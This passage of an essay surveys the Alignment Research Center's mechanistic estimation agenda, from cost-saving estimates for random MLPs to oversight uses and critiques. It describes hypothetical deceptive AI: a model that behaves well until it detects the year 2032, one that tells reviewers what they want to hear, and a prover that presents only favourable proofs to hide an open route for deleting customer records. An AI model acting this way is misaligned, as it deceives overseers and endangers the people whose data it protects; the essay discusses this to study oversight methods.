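The strongest result so far is in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026). A multilayer perceptron (MLP) is a simple network in which each layer multiplies its inputs by a table of weights and then applies a fixed function to each result. Wu and colleagues used a refined form of cumulant propagation to estimate the average output of MLPs with random weights on Gaussian inputs. They started with the cumulants of the inputs, which are known exactly, and calculated approximate cumulants for each layer in turn, without running the network.

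For networks with 256 units per layer and two hidden layers, their best methods matched the accuracy of sampling with about a thousandth of the arithmetic. With four hidden layers, they needed between a tenth and a hundredth. With eight, the methods did worse than sampling once they tracked cumulants up to the fourth order. In theory, the advantage over sampling grows in proportion to width, so the methods will outperform sampling at any fixed depth if the network is wide enough. Their proof covers networks with polynomial activation functions, but the experiments used more common functions. Whether any mechanistic method can match sampling on very deep random networks is an open problem.

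These figures count arithmetic operations. According to the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, the methods often take longer to run than sampling, because nobody has seriously tried to optimize them for hardware.

The results for rare events are more relevant to safety. Wu and colleagues had the network's last step output whether a value exceeded a threshold, which it rarely did, and estimated how often this happened. With the same amount of arithmetic, sampling could run the network 5,695 times. If an event is much rarer than one in 5,695, that many runs will usually contain no examples, and guessing zero is more accurate than sampling. Their method had an error of less than 30% for probabilities of around one in 570,000, about 100 times lower. Sampling would need roughly six million runs to be that accurate.

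But all these networks had random weights. In a trained network, specific relationships between many units can become important, and a method that assumes they are negligible will miss them. Wu and colleagues did use their estimates to train a small network to imitate another one. This worked, although slightly less efficiently than ordinary training.

*Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) describes earlier experiments on rare behavior in trained transformer language models with one to four layers. The most successful method still involved running the model many times. It searched for inputs that would trigger the rare output and then corrected for having chosen them. It did better than extrapolating from the model's activations, and both did better than plain sampling.

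### What an estimator could add to oversight

To show by audit that a heuristic fails at most once in a million cases, an overseer needs about three million correct answers. An estimator could in principle show this from the weights, without seeing a single failure. Hilton's example is a model that behaves well until it detects that the year is 2032. A good enough analysis of the weights might reveal this, but no test on ordinary inputs from 2026 would.

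In the software review, the overseer would have to turn "how often does the AI approve a change that exposes customer records?" into a precise mathematical expression. ARC has considered using a slower, trusted model to judge whether an action is catastrophic. The overseer would then estimate how often the trusted model would output "yes", a quantity defined by the two models' weights and a distribution of inputs. If the trusted model is wrong about how the web framework works, however, the estimate will reflect that mistake.

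An estimator might also show whether an AI reached its answer in the usual way. ARC calls this mechanistic anomaly detection. Suppose a set of arguments Π explains why the reviewing AI's verdicts on past code changes were right. For a new change, the estimator uses only those arguments to estimate how good the AI's verdict should be. If Π gives no reason to expect a good verdict but the verdict looks good, the AI has reached it by some other route. It may have recognized what the reviewers wanted to hear. This would help check for faithful use, which rerunning the AI cannot do when the heuristic is part of the AI.

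This is still only a hope. The Alignment Research Center acknowledges that nobody has turned it into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, and has mostly set it aside while working on why models perform well at all.

### A prover who presents only favorable arguments

A correct proof settles the question no matter who wrote it, but a correct heuristic argument can make an estimate worse. Suppose A, B and C are each +1 or −1, and we estimate their sum as 0. Somebody proves that A = 1, so we raise the estimate to 1. If B and C are both −1, the true sum is −1, and our first estimate was closer. This sometimes happens by bad luck, but a dishonest prover can make it happen on purpose.

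Suppose an uploaded file has 50 possible routes to the function that deletes customer records, and the default estimate gives each route a 2% chance of being open. If the routes are independent, the chance that at least one is open is about 64%. The AI then proves that 49 of them are closed, and the estimate falls to 2%. All 49 proofs are correct, but the AI left out the last route because it had found that route open.

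An opponent who knows about the open route can point it out. But debate doesn't always solve the problem, because one side may need more arguments than the other. To adapt an example from Christiano and colleagues, suppose a quantity is the sum of 900 hidden values. A third of them are +2 and the rest are −1, so the sum is zero. Each argument reveals one value. Alice wants a high estimate and reveals only values of +2, while Bob reveals only values of −1. After 200 arguments each, the estimate is 400 − 200 = 200. It reaches 300 when Alice runs out, and returns to zero only when Bob has revealed all of his values.

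For some infinite sums, the estimate in such a debate keeps growing forever even though the true sum is finite. Proven limits on a quantity don't always make its estimate settle either. Christiano and colleagues describe a quantity that must lie between −1 and 1, but new arguments can keep pushing its estimate from nearly −1 to nearly 1 and back.

An obfuscated argument contains a false claim for Bob to find, but here Alice has made no mistake, so checking her arguments more carefully would not help.

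One response is to account for how the prover chose its arguments. Suppose an AI can prove that a route is closed in 90% of the cases where it is. The missing proof for the last route then raises the chance that it is open from 2% to about 17%. This is a sensible reaction, but it requires knowing what the AI could have proved. A heuristic estimator, as Christiano and colleagues define it, uses only the content of the arguments, with no assumptions about who selected them.

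The overseer could also pick at random what to reveal, instead of letting the prover choose. In the example with 900 values, revealing 400 at random would typically give an estimate within about 20 of the truth, compared with an error of 200 in the debate. But random selection makes no use of the prover's knowledge of what matters, and it would usually miss the single open route if there were thousands of routes.

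Some estimates may be stable enough that cherry-picking arguments does not matter. Once an estimator has seen the full argument about twin primes, no further argument should change its estimate much unless it contains a major discovery in number theory. Christiano and colleagues want a formal estimator to have this stability even against deliberately misleading arguments. An overseer could then let an opponent try to move the estimate, and rely on it only if the opponent fails. They suspect that cherry-picking does lasting damage only to estimates of badly behaved quantities, but they can't yet say which quantities those are. They write that if estimates of ordinary quantities were also vulnerable, that would call the whole project into question.

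ARC's current plan gives a prover less freedom to choose which arguments to present. In a 2026 comment on *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, Christiano describes learning a single explanation for a whole model during training, with roughly as many parameters as the model. The explanation has to account for the model in general, so nobody selects it to support one particular claim. A very specific question may still need extra advice, about as long as the question. If an untrusted AI supplied that advice, the advice could again be selective.

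Building the explanation also requires observing the training. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that no efficient observer can learn more from its code than from its inputs and outputs. If a model's weights were scrambled in this way, efficient analysis of the finished model would reveal no more than running it. ARC therefore wants to record each piece of structure as training adds it. An overseer who receives only the finished weights could not do this.

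### Doubts about the agenda

The most detailed criticism comes from David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025 and wrote *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* after leaving. Matolcsi accepts that every surprising mathematical fact might have a short explanation, but points out that a language model also contains facts about the world. The model predicts "Obama" after "Barack", and nothing inside the model explains why. An explanation has to take such facts as given. But an explanation that also takes "the model behaves nicely when asked to" as given is useless for safety, and it is unclear how to decide which facts an explanation may assume.

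The opposite danger is explaining too much. A model may have learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth without having learned that gravity explains both. A program that searches for the best explanation could run out of computing time rediscovering Newton's theory, which the model never used, before it found anything deceptive.

Christiano replied in 2026 that ARC no longer tries to draw such a line. Anything that follows from computation alone needs an explanation. Only facts about the outside data can go unexplained, and the method should prefer the simplest set of such facts. One simple fact is that "Obama" follows "Barack". The claim that a model always behaves nicely is about as complicated as the model itself, so a method that prefers simple facts would look for an explanation of that behavior. This answer is reasonable in principle, but ARC has not tested it and plans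 to do so only once it can explain networks in purely computational settings. Another ARC researcher conceded to Matolcsi that no realistic application can avoid the problem, since any model worth worrying about will have learned from real data.

The Alignment Research Center also has no nontrivial example in which it fully understands how to identify structure in a computation and pass it to an estimator. It says that continued failure to find one would be "a huge red flag". The success with random networks does not count as such an example, because those networks have no learned structure to identify.

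In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Christiano describes the agenda as two bets. The first is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, which Christiano considers very likely. The second is that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the phenomenon, so that a search running alongside training could keep up. Christiano gives the second bet less than even odds, and ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete. If the agenda is going to fail, Christiano thinks there is a significant chance that ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months.
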